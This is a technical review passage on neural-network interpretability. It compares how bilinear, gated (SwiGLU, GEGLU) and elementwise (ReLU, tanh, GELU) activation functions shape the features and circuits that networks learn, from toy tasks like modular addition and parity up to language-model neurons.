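The only work found that trained bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks on the same tasks is an unreviewed forum post, which the site rejected automatically. Its measures do not support its conclusion that bilinear networks learn the cleanest mechanisms. The three tasks were addition and multiplication with p = 97 and finding the next node on a cycle of 400, and all the networks solved them. For addition, the post used an entropy to measure how evenly each network's logits spread over Fourier components. The bilinear network scored 4.33, SwiGLU 2.87 and ReLU 0.37. The post's "ground truth" of 4.57 is ln 97, the entropy of an equal spread over 97 components, so a network scores best by using every frequency. A perfect solution with five frequencies, each of which takes up two components, would score only ln 10, or 2.30. The bilinear score is also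 too high for a clean solution. Each number was represented by a 32-entry vector, which limits the bilinear network's operator to rank 32, and a clean pattern of that rank could score at most ln 32, or 3.47. Much of the measured energy must therefore lie outside the correct pattern. The same limit affects the multiplication result, where the post counted about 25 important dimensions in the bilinear network and more than 90 in the ReLU network, which had no such limit. For the cycle, the post repeatedly multiplied each network's table of predicted probabilities by itself, which favours networks that make confident predictions, however they arrive at them. The bilinear network also received the two numbers through separate matrices while the others received them together, so the networks differed in more than their nonlinearity.

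### Other groups and parity

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of all ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order of the two rearrangements matters, so placing the elements on circles does not work in general.

For groups in general, matrices take the place of the circles used for modular addition. A representation of a group assigns a matrix R(a) to each element a, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. Networks can score an answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the correct combination of a and b. For modular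 addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied universality using group composition. According to Morwani and colleagues, its one-layer ReLU networks and transformers learned this matrix method, and their weights were combinations of the entries of such representations. Morwani and colleagues proved a matching result for squaring networks on a class of groups that includes the rearrangements of up to five objects. In the network with the largest margin, each unit's weights belong to one representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears. When they trained a squaring network on rearrangements of five objects, every unit ended up with a single representation.

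The ReLU and squaring networks therefore appear to learn the same kind of feature here too, although the two results come from different experiments. It is less certain that they use the features in the same way. Weights built from a representation fit the matrix method, but other calculations can start from the same weights, just as the clock and the pizza both start from circles. Researchers have to test the intermediate steps to find out which calculation a particular network performs. Morwani and colleagues also find that for some other groups the best network uses only some of the representations, so the set of features depends on the group even when the nonlinearity is the same.

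Parity is a task where the nonlinearity might matter more. The input is n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the output is the product of k of them. For k = 2 this is XOR in another notation. Morwani and colleagues studied units that raise their input to the power k, and proved that the best network gives the k relevant inputs weights of equal size and the rest zero weight. It needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ units, with different combinations of plus and minus signs on those weights. For k = 4 that means eight units, and a network they trained with n = 10 matched the prediction.

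A ReLU network can also solve parity by counting. Four ReLU units with biases can add up the four relevant inputs and produce an output that zigzags between +1 and −1 as the total rises. Each unit gives all four inputs a plus sign, so the units represent the count, and none of the eight sign patterns needs to appear. This hand-built solution shows that the two kinds of unit can solve parity with different features, but it is unclear which solution training would find in a ReLU network, because Morwani and colleagues' theorem and experiment do not cover that case. A single layer of power units cannot reproduce the zigzag exactly with so few units, while ReLU units could approximate the polynomial solution. Parity would therefore be a better test than modular addition of whether nonlinearities lead to different algorithms, since the ReLU and squaring solutions to modular addition are so similar.

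### A hidden rule in images

A challenge based on MNIST also has a known answer. Each image's label depends on its similarity to a hidden target image, and contestants had to work out this rule from a trained network. Researchers found the rule by reverse-engineering a standard network. Pearce and colleagues then trained a bilinear network on the same task and read the same rule from a single eigenvector.

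One eigenvector can be enough to recognise both the target and its negative, as this task requires, because (t·x)² is large for both, where t is the target pattern. ReLU units can express the same rule as ReLU(t·x) + ReLU(−t·x), which equals |t·x|. Both networks would then have the target as a feature and respond to both it and its negative, although the bilinear network's response would grow with the square of t·x.

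This agreement is limited evidence that the networks learned the same algorithm. The labels came from the rule, so any network that predicts them accurately must follow it closely on the data, whatever its internal steps. The result does show that the right explanation took much less work to find from the bilinear network's weights. To show that the circuits match, one would also have to show that the standard network stores the target as one direction, rather than assembling it from many smaller features spread over its layers.

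## Does the nonlinearity change how a network arranges what it learns?

Two networks can solve the same task and still arrange their hidden activations differently. They can differ in whether inputs with the same label end up close together, and in whether each property has its own unit or is spread over many. The activation function affects both. The best evidence comes from comparing ReLU with tanh, while the evidence for bilinear layers is so far mostly calculations.

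### Four clusters and two labels

Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on a small classification task. They drew four random points, x₁ to x₄, and added noise around each to make four clusters. Clusters 1 and 2 belonged to one class, and clusters 3 and 4 to the other. Because clusters 1 and 2 share a label, a network can classify them correctly whether its hidden layer keeps or discards the difference between them.

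They measured the arrangement of the hidden layer in several ways:

- Target alignment is the CKA score between the hidden layer and the labels, and input alignment is the score between the hidden layer and the inputs.
- The parallelism score is high if the step from one class to the other has the same direction whichever clusters we compare, such as from x₃ to x₁ and from x₄ to x₂.
- Generalisation across conditions is the accuracy of a linear classifier that learns to separate the classes from clusters 1 and 3 only, when tested on clusters 2 and 4.
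- Decodability is how well a linear classifier can recover a given grouping of the clusters, including groupings the network never had to learn, such as 1 and 3 against 2 and 4.

Alleman and colleagues found that tanh networks scored high on target alignment, parallelism and generalisation across conditions, while ReLU networks had higher input alignment. A linear classifier could recover both the trained labels and the untrained groupings well from either type of network. During training, the untrained groupings became easier to recover from ReLU networks and harder to recover from tanh networks.

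The difference depends on the positions of the clusters. When Alleman and colleagues gradually moved the centres from an XOR arrangement, whose classes no straight line can separate, to one with four equally spaced points, tanh networks switched to a label-based arrangement almost as soon as the classes became slightly separable. ReLU networks changed gradually and always kept clear signs of the input structure. With enough noise in the training data, tanh networks instead changed abruptly to a more ReLU-like arrangement.

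The pattern also held in larger networks. With 32 clusters and five labels, networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers became more aligned with the labels from layer to layer, and the final layer was more aligned in tanh networks than in ReLU networks. The gap was larger on the harder of two tasks, where the labels depended on a combination of five binary variables instead of two. Alleman and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and STL-10, merging the ten classes into five pairs so that each label again covered two kinds of input. The activation function had the same effect in every case, though its size varied.

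### Why tanh and ReLU differ

The explanation uses the update Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ, which assumes the output weights stay fixed and the network's errors are the same size on every cluster. Without a nonlinearity, f′ is constant, so every unit moves along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the direction that separates the classes. Any movement along x₁ − x₂, which separates two clusters of the same class, must therefore come from the nonlinearity.

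As described earlier, ReLU's slope strengthens a unit's initial preferences, while tanh's slope weakens them. A ReLU unit that initially responds to cluster 1 but not to cluster 2 therefore specialises in cluster 1, while a tanh unit with the same initial preference ends up responding to the whole class.

Unlike ReLU, tanh flattens out on both sides, and it is symmetric and nearly linear around zero. To test which difference matters more, Alleman and colleagues trained networks with min(max(z, 0), 1), a ReLU that stops rising at 1. These networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though the function has a corner at zero. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect, so the flattening on both sides is the main cause of the difference between tanh and ReLU networks.

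GELU and Swish, like ReLU, keep rising for large positive inputs, so by this reasoning networks that use them should behave more like ReLU networks than tanh networks. SwiGLU networks probably do too. In a unit (w·x)·Swish(v·x), the update to w weights each example by Swish(v·x), which is close to zero when the gate is closed. The unit therefore learns mainly from examples that open its gate, much as a ReLU unit learns from examples that activate it. The contrast between tanh and ReLU is good evidence that an activation function can change the arrangement, but it doesn't show that the activations used in current language models differ from one another in this way.

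How far ReLU units specialise also depends on the data. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) compares ReLU networks trained with the same settings on two sets of 50-dimensional inputs. Most units fired on less than 10% of the inputs when these covered a sphere evenly, whereas units typically fired on a moderate share when the inputs lay along 20 lines. A quadratic fits units that rarely fire poorly, so training on evenly spread inputs leads ReLU networks towards the units that a bilinear layer is worst at imitating.

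### What the update predicts for squaring units

Alleman and colleagues did not test squaring or bilinear units, but their formula gives a prediction. The rest of this subsection is a derivation under their simplifying assumptions, not an experimental finding. For f(z) = z², the slope is 2z, so

Δw = 2 Σᵢ εᵢ (w·xᵢ) xᵢ = 2Mw, where M = Σᵢ εᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

*Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank and Avoidance of the First* (2026), a paper on training quadratic networks, gives an update of the same form for a network with fixed output weights.

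M is an error-weighted second-moment matrix. Each of its entries is the product of two input entries, weighted by the example's error and summed over the examples. Like the interaction matrix, M is symmetric and has perpendicular eigenvectors. At each step, the part of w along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue grows by a fixed percentage, and the part along one with a negative eigenvalue shrinks. If M keeps the same eigenvectors for long enough, w ends up pointing along the one with the largest eigenvalue.

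For a unit whose output favours the first class, the errors are +e on clusters 1 and 2 and −e on clusters 3 and 4, so

M = e(x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ − x₃x₃ᵀ − x₄x₄ᵀ)

The noise around the centres adds the same amount to all four terms, so it drops out on average. Random points in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length. In that case, w·x₁ and w·x₂ grow by the same factor while w·x₃ and w·x₄ shrink towards zero.

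Suppose a unit starts with w·x₁ = 0.3 and w·x₂ = −0.1. The table shows what happens if training adds 3 in the linear and ReLU cases, or multiplies by 10 in the squaring case.

| Unit | w·x₁ | w·x₂ | Output for cluster 1 | Output for cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| ReLU | 3.3 | −0.1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Squaring | 3 | −1 | 9 | 1 |

The linear unit loses most of its initial preference for cluster 1, as a tanh unit would. The ReLU unit comes to specialise completely in cluster 1. The squaring unit keeps its initial preference, since its outputs began at 0.09 and 0.01, the same ratio of nine to one.

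A bilinear unit (w·x)(v·x) follows a related rule. The updates are Δw = Mv and Δv = Mw, and adding and subtracting them gives

Δ(w + v) = M(w + v) and Δ(w − v) = −M(w − v)

By the polarization identity, the unit's output is ¼[((w+v)·x)² − ((w−v)·x)²]. The first square grows on clusters 1 and 2, and the second grows on clusters 3 and 4. So each bilinear unit becomes positive for one class and negative for the other, whereas a squaring unit responds to only one class.

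For a wide layer with normally distributed starting weights, we can calculate the alignment scores that this growth would produce on the four cluster centres:

| Hidden layer | Target alignment | Input alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the arrangement of the inputs | 0.58 | 1 |
| Squaring units | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Bilinear units | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Keeps only the labels | 1 | 0.58 |

The prediction puts squaring and bilinear layers between the two extremes. This prediction would change if the weights started very small and had to grow for a long time. Random centres are never exactly perpendicular or equally long, so one eigenvalue is slightly larger than the rest, and with enough growth the weights would align with its eigenvector. The weights of all squaring units with the same output weight would then point in the same direction, and the hidden layer would contain only two distinct signals.

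More surprisingly, if the XOR clusters are on the corners of a square centred on zero, the hidden layer should be arranged entirely by the labels, with a target alignment of 1. With x₂ = −x₁ and x₄ = −x₃, M becomes 2e(x₁x₁ᵀ − x₃x₃ᵀ), so w grows along x₁, and the unit gives the same output for x₁ and −x₁ and almost nothing for the other two corners. Alleman and colleagues found low target alignment on XOR for both tanh and ReLU. They considered this unsurprising because one layer cannot arrange its activations by the XOR labels. This holds for tanh and ReLU layers, but a squaring layer can do it. A bilinear network should therefore differ most from tanh and ReLU networks on XOR, where those two look alike.

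These assumptions do not hold in real training, where output weights change, errors do not stay equal across clusters, and deeper layers receive inputs that change. But the four-cluster task is small, so the prediction would be easy to check by adding bilinear units to the original experiment.

### How similar is early training?

Networks that end up with different arrangements may still begin learning the same way. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) analyses the first steps of gradient descent in a two-layer network. At first, the matrix of correlations between labels and inputs determines how both layers change. The activation function's linear part only affects how fast they change, and the rest contributes smaller corrections. ReLU, GELU and Swish all have the same linear part, z/2, so networks that use them should start learning in the same directions.

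For some data, the agreement with linear networks lasts throughout training. Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with two layers and no biases learn exactly as linear networks do if the data meet certain symmetry conditions. In a simple case, every example x with error ε is paired with an example −x with error −ε. A ReLU unit is active on exactly one of the two. Its update is εx if it is active on x, and (−ε)(−x), which is also εx, if it is active on −x. A linear unit receives both updates, so the ReLU unit moves in the same direction at half the speed.

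That proof did not include biases. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that adding them simplifies learning. In its experiments, ReLU networks with biases learned much as linear networks with biases do. Even on problems that a linear network cannot solve, the two kinds matched for a while early in training, and their hidden layers had a similar, highly structured arrangement. Biases also produced an early linear phase on image classification and strengthened the networks' tendency to over-represent features associated with simple tasks. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that linear networks with biases move early in training towards the best constant answer, which ignores the input.

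This is evidence for convergence, but the match on harder problems was temporary. In Alleman and colleagues' analysis, too, a ReLU unit that starts in its linear region first moves along the direction that separates the classes, and specialises only when some examples fall below its threshold. Networks can therefore learn similarly at first and still end up with different features.

The argument also doesn't extend to squaring or bilinear units without biases, because they have no linear part. With the paired examples above, a squaring unit receives an update of 2ε(w·x)x from x and the opposite update from −x, so it learns nothing. Biases help, because a bilinear unit with biases b and c contains the linear term (cw + bv)·x, but that term starts at zero if both biases do. Quadratic networks also tend to learn slowly at first, since each update is proportional to weights that may be small.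 *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) finds that, on normally distributed data, their error plateaus before dropping sharply, and that the length of the plateau grows with the logarithm of the number of input dimensions. Someone comparing bilinear and ReLU networks after a fixed number of early steps could therefore conclude that they learn different features when one is only learning them later.

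### Why features line up with units

CKA is unaffected by rotations, so none of the alignment scores above show whether features line up with individual units. An elementwise activation could cause them to line up. Rotating the input to a ReLU layer and rotating its output back produces a different function, so the unit axes differ from all other directions.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether this affects what networks learn. He trained small autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, with activation functions that act along directions other than the unit axes. One network had 24 units and applied tanh along 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around the directions he had chosen rather than the unit axes. They had not clustered this way before training. The layer he measured did not come directly after an activation function,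 so the clusters came from the weights the network had learned.

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the special directions. He compared ordinary tanh, applied to each unit, with a version that shrinks the whole vector according to its length and treats every direction alike. The two functions are identical along the unit axes. Activations tended to form discrete clusters organised around those axes with ordinary tanh, but stayed spread out with the other version. Variants of leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero, differed in a similar way. Only the activation function changed, so these are causal experiments, but the networks were small and reconstructing images is an unusual task.

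In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a result about two networks that both use ReLU, or both use softplus, a smoothed ReLU. Suppose that a linear map plus a constant converts one network's inputs to the nonlinearity into the other's, and that the same is true at the next layer. Then every unit whose nonlinearity the task uses must match a single unit in the other network. This holds for ReLU because its corner at zero makes each unit bend the next layer's input where the unit's own input crosses zero. A linear map cannot move or remove that bend, so the other network must have a unit that bends in the same place.

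A second theorem assumes agreement only at the final layer and shows that the earlier layers agree too. It requires networks without redundant units, and it can fail for rare combinations of weights. It is uncertain whether trained networks meet these conditions. Few neurons in GPT-2 models have clear counterparts in models trained from different seeds, so language models seem either to violate the conditions or to lack exact linear agreement. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate agreement, but they do not calculate its constants for real architectures.

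The theorem covers pairs of networks with the same activation function, and its argument fails for squaring units because a square has no corner. A layer of squaring units whose outputs are summed with equal weight computes (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + …, the squared length of Wx. Rotating Wx does not change its length, so many different sets of units compute the same function. Gradient descent does not favor any of these sets either, because the update for the whole matrix is 2WM, so rotating the starting weights rotates all the later weights in the same way.

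In an ordinary bilinear layer, units have different output weights for different outputs, which removes some or all of this freedom. There is still less reason to expect single units to be meaningful in a bilinear network than in a ReLU network. The eigenvectors of its interaction matrices are better to compare, because they depend only on the function being computed.

### An activation function designed for interpretability

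Researchers have also changed the activation function of language models on purpose to make their neurons easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, noted that GELU(z) is close to z·sigmoid(1.7z) and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, with the largest share going to the largest number. SoLU is not elementwise, because each unit's output depends on the other units. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but reduces (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It therefore largely preserves a feature that has its own neuron but greatly weakens one spread over many neurons.

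Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, one standard and one SoLU, with 1 to 64 layers. For five of the sizes, evaluators looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading the text that activated it most strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the standard models and 60% in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer models, which had about 50 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, at 33% and 42%. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent ideas too complex to recognise in two minutes.

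SoLU alone made the models perform like standard ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, made them perform like standard models within about 5% of their size. The normalisation may account for part of the gain in interpretability, because a 16-layer model with that step but no SoLU scored about halfway between standard and SoLU models.

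The normalisation may also have undone part of SoLU's intended effect. If a feature spread over many neurons produces only small activations, the normalisation scales them up again before the next matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues worried that such features were still present in the model but in a form an observer would overlook. In an informal check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after normalisation than before.

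They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure itself, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active can respond to many others when weakly active. The experiment therefore shows that the activation function can change which features are easy to see in single neurons, but not that the SoLU models learned different features. The hidden features suggest that these models may have kept many of the same features in another form.

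### Does a new arrangement mean new features?

Two networks with the same features can arrange them quite differently. For example, one ReLU network for XOR has hidden units that compute ReLU(a−b) and ReLU(b−a). Multiplying the first unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the outputs, features and circuit unchanged, but the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is only 0.75 on the four inputs.

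Theiss, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study changes of this kind, which alter the weights but not the function. Under one condition, such changes can bring a network's similarity to any chosen arrangement close to 1 or −1. The activation function limits this, however. They describe an arrangement to which no ReLU network can have a positive similarity. Their proof relies on ReLU outputs never being negative, so it does not apply to bilinear units.

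Rescaling probably does not explain the difference between tanh and ReLU networks. A linear classifier can largely compensate for a change of scale, but the untrained groupings became harder to decode from tanh networks and easier to decode from ReLU networks. Alleman and colleagues tracked the weights of individual units and saw them move in different directions. When they gave each cluster two labels, about half of the ReLU units came to respond mainly to one cluster, but the tanh units did not.

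ReLU and tanh networks give the same outputs on the task, and their hidden layers contain much of the same information, though tanh networks keep less information that isn't needed to predict the labels. Their individual features differ, because many ReLU units each detect a single cluster, while tanh units detect a class. Their circuits also differ slightly, since a ReLU network has to add up its cluster detectors to recognise a class.

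A change of basis is harder to classify. If a feature can be any direction, rotating a hidden layer leaves its features intact. But an elementwise activation acts on the unit axes, so two networks with the same features at different angles to those axes must use different weights to compute with them. Their circuits could need separate explanations even if the networks share every feature. We should expect this when comparing a ReLU layer with a bilinear layer, because there is more reason for features to line up with units in the ReLU layer.

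The effect probably also depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* searched for the best activation function for image classification and found functions nearly identical to ReLU and GELU. For tabular data, regression, and algorithmic tasks that show grokking, other functions did better. Agreement between activation functions on images may therefore not extend to those tasks.

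The strongest claim that activation functions change circuits comes from work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their activations back into themselves at each step. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained recurrent networks with several activation functions on neuroscience tasks. The networks differed in the geometry of their activity, in what single units responded to, and in the states where the activity settled. Tolmachev and Engel then distilled the networks into simpler models and concluded that the circuits were qualitatively different. The networks also behaved differently on inputs unlike those in training, so their internal differences were not just a matter of scale or rotation. Feedforward layers may diverge less, because a recurrent network applies its nonlinearity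 repeatedly to its own output, which lets small differences build up.

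## Do language models with different feedforward layers share features and circuits?

Language models with bilinear, gated and elementwise feedforward layers predict text about equally well, but it is unclear whether they use the same features. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained bilinear, gated and GELU language models on the same data and compared their features. The evidence is indirect and comes from circuits in bilinear models, neurons in SwiGLU models, and comparisons between models that differ in much more than their feedforward layers.

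### How close are the models in performance?

Performance matters here because a model that predicts text better may have features a weaker model lacks, whatever their nonlinearities. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained transformers with eight types of feedforward layer to fill in missing stretches of web text. Layers with one input matrix had 3,072 hidden units and layers with two had 2,048, so every model had the same number of weights and needed the same amount of computation. The table gives each model's log-perplexity, an error measure where lower is better.

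| Feedforward layer | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| GLU with a sigmoid | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

The second projection matters more than the activation function. Replacing ReLU with GELU or Swish made little difference by the end of training, while the bilinear layer, which has the second projection but no activation function, achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a similar advantage for gated layers in models with 223 million weights. The standard transformer reached a loss of 1.865 and the GELU version 1.863, compared with 1.832 for ReGLU and 1.807 for GEGLU. Shazeer had no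 explanation for why these layers work better.

The smallest gaps in the table could be noise. Repeated short runs of the same model had standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.010, and Shazeer trained only one full-length model of each type. The bilinear model was 0.003 worse than ReGLU and 0.012 worse than SwiGLU. After fine-tuning, it scored slightly lower than SwiGLU on two collections of language tasks (83.79 against 84.36, and 73.81 against 74.56) and about the same on a question-answering test.

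The bilinear model's loss fell by about 0.10 each time its training doubled. At that rate, it would need about 8% more training to match SwiGLU's loss, and the ReLU model would need about 20% more to match the bilinear model's. Both figures are probably too low, because loss falls more slowly late in training. Still, differences in performance affect a comparison between bilinear and SwiGLU models less than one between bilinear and ReLU models.

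Smaller models give similar results. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the bilinear and ReGLU models both had a loss of 1.337, and SwiGLU had 1.336. This near-tie could disappear if the gated layers were implemented more efficiently.

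Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, measured how much web text four larger models, each with about 500 million weights, needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The models combined either SwiGLU or bilinear feedforward layers with either softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of feedforward layer made almost no difference to the amount of text needed. The model with both bilinear components needed about 4% more than the standard one.

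That 4% is uncertain. Bilinear attention added about 10% more weights, and Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. At the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial variants did much worse, which Riggs suspects is because the training code came from a project that had tuned its settings for softmax attention at that size. The work is an unreviewed forum post, but its result for feedforward layers agrees with the other two comparisons. If bilinear and SwiGLU models turned out to have very different features, a difference in performance would probably not be the reason.

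### The negation circuit

The negation circuit described earlier is the most detailed one from a bilinear language model. Pearce and colleagues found it in layer 4 of their TinyStories model. They first trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the feedforward layer, which gave them one list of input features and another of output features. For a chosen output feature, they took its encoder direction as u and computed the interaction matrix Q. The strength of the interaction between input features j and k is then

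fⱼᵀQfₖ

where fⱼ and fₖ are the features' decoder directions. Multiplying each interaction by the activations of its two input features, adding the results and applying ReLU gives an estimate of the output feature's activation. The data affect the interactions only through the SAEs.

Pearce and colleagues' not-good output feature promotes words like "good" after a negation, and their not-bad feature promotes words like "bad". The two features' decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

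The not-good feature's strongest interactions are AND-like interactions between negation and negative words. An input feature that promotes positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction. These interactions are much larger than usual, since the standard deviation across pairs of different features is 0.004.

The circuit's two main eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, show how one quadratic function can serve both output features. Let s be the sentiment signal, which is 1 when the model expects a negative word and −1 when it expects a positive one, and let n be 1 when there is a negation and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the two signals are perpendicular directions of equal length and that the eigenvectors lie halfway between them. The output is then

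0.62(s + n)²/2 − 0.66(s − n)²/2

The table follows from this formula and does not contain measurements from the model.

| Expected word | Negation | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (s = 1) | No | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Neither (s = 0) | Yes | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative (s = 1) | Yes | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Positive (s = −1) | Yes | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

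The negative output in the last row activates the not-bad feature, which points in the opposite direction. So the same pair of eigenvectors handles both "not good" and "not bad".

The two eigenvectors only partly explain the not-good feature's activation. Their correlation with it is 0.66, so they account for about 44% of its variance. On inputs where the feature is active, the correlation is 0.76, or about 58% of the variance. The evidence for the circuit consists of weights and correlations, and Pearce and colleagues do not report removing the circuit to see whether the model then mishandles negation.

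This computation does not require a bilinear layer. One SwiGLU unit with the negation signal as its gate computes s·Swish(n), which is 0 without a negation and 0.73s with one. Two ReLU units can also do it, since ReLU(s+n−1) − ReLU(n−s−1) equals s when n is 1 and 0 when n is 0 (for s between −1 and 1). These constructions do not show that training finds either solution. Pearce and colleagues trained ReGLU and SwiGLU models on the same stories, but they compared only the losses and did not look for a similar circuit. They expect one to be harder to find in a conventional layer, so failing to find it would not prove that it was absent.

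### How many directions does a feature depend on?

The negation circuit is one hand-picked example, so Pearce and colleagues also tested whether other features can be reduced to a few eigenvectors. They used the TinyStories model and two larger bilinear models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million weights. In each model, they took the output features of a feedforward layer about two thirds of the way through and approximated each feature's activation using only its top eigenvectors.

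Approximating a feature with one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75, though the paper gives no exact share. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The approximation was best for large activations, which are usually the easiest to interpret.

The result depends heavily on the SAE. In the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before:

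| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The five SAEs have nearly the same reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality. But the layer would look complicated judging by features from the shortest run and fairly simple judging by features from the longest. Someone who compared two models with SAEs at different stages of training could mistake that difference for an effect of the nonlinearity.

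There is no comparable figure for SwiGLU or GELU models, because their layers have no exact interaction matrix. Their features could also depend on only a few input directions. If the combination of "not" and a following word with a certain sentiment helps predict text, any competent model would benefit from computing it from those two signals. Testing this would require a method that works on both kinds of model, such as removing all but a few input directions and measuring how well the output features are preserved.

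### What neurons do in gated models

SwiGLU neurons are the closest equivalent to bilinear units in deployed models, and researchers can learn something about these neurons from their weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 models that use SwiGLU or GEGLU, drawn from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families.

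Each neuron in these models has a gate vector g, which feeds the activation function, a linear input vector w, and an output vector o. It adds

(w·x) Swish(g·x) o

to the model's running total. Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by whether the output vector points in the same direction as one of the vectors that read the input. They count two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5. In the table, r is the direction that the neuron writes to, and c is a separate direction that acts as a condition. The last column is a derivation from the formulas, since they did not study bilinear models.

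| Type of neuron | Vectors | Effect when the gate is open | Nearest bilinear unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | w and g along r, w in the same direction as o | adds more of what it detects | (r·x)² r |
| Depletion | w and g along r, w opposite to o | removes what it detects | −(r·x)² r |
| Conditional enrichment | w along r, g along c | adds to r or −r, whichever is present | (r·x)(c·x) r |
| Conditional depletion | w opposite to o, g along c | reduces r or −r, whichever is present | −(r·x)(c·x) r |
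| Proportional change | g along r, w along c | adds or removes r, depending on c | (r·x)(c·x) r |
| Orthogonal output | neither w nor g along o | writes a direction it does not read | (w·x)(g·x) o |

The six types of gated neuron correspond to three types of bilinear unit, because some of the distinctions disappear. A bilinear unit has no gate, so its two input vectors are interchangeable, and conditional enrichment becomes the same as proportional change. Reversing c also turns conditional enrichment into conditional depletion. A unit that enriches r also depletes −r, because (r·x)² is positive for both.

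The bilinear unit matches the SwiGLU neuron less well when the gate input is often strongly negative. For example, suppose an enrichment neuron's three vectors all equal r. If r·x = 2, the SwiGLU neuron adds 3.5r and the bilinear unit adds 4r. If r·x = −2, the SwiGLU neuron adds only 0.48r, while the bilinear unit still adds 4r. The match is therefore good if the direction r is either present or absent, and poor if −r is also common.

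Gerstner and Schütze found that the small negative values of Swish sometimes matter. When c is weakly negative, a conditional enrichment neuron reduces r instead of adding to it. A bilinear unit does the same at full strength, so the standard neuron acts a little like a bilinear one here. Anyone who treats Swish as a smooth ReLU would miss this behaviour.

In all 12 models, enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers, and later layers tended towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help the model gather information about a concept, an early step in recalling facts. Bilinear models might show the same pattern, but researchers would have to run them on text to find out. A unit that computes (r·x)² r enriches when r·x is positive and depletes when it is negative, and the weights alone don't show which sign occurs in practice.

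Another common pattern, called double checking, may be harder for a bilinear unit to copy. Many neurons have gate and input vectors that are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. Such a neuron activates strongly and positively only when both vectors detect the concept, so it needs two separate pieces of evidence. If both signals are strongly negative, the gate's output is close to zero, and so is the neuron's. A bilinear unit would multiply the two negative numbers and activate strongly and positively, as if it had found the concept.

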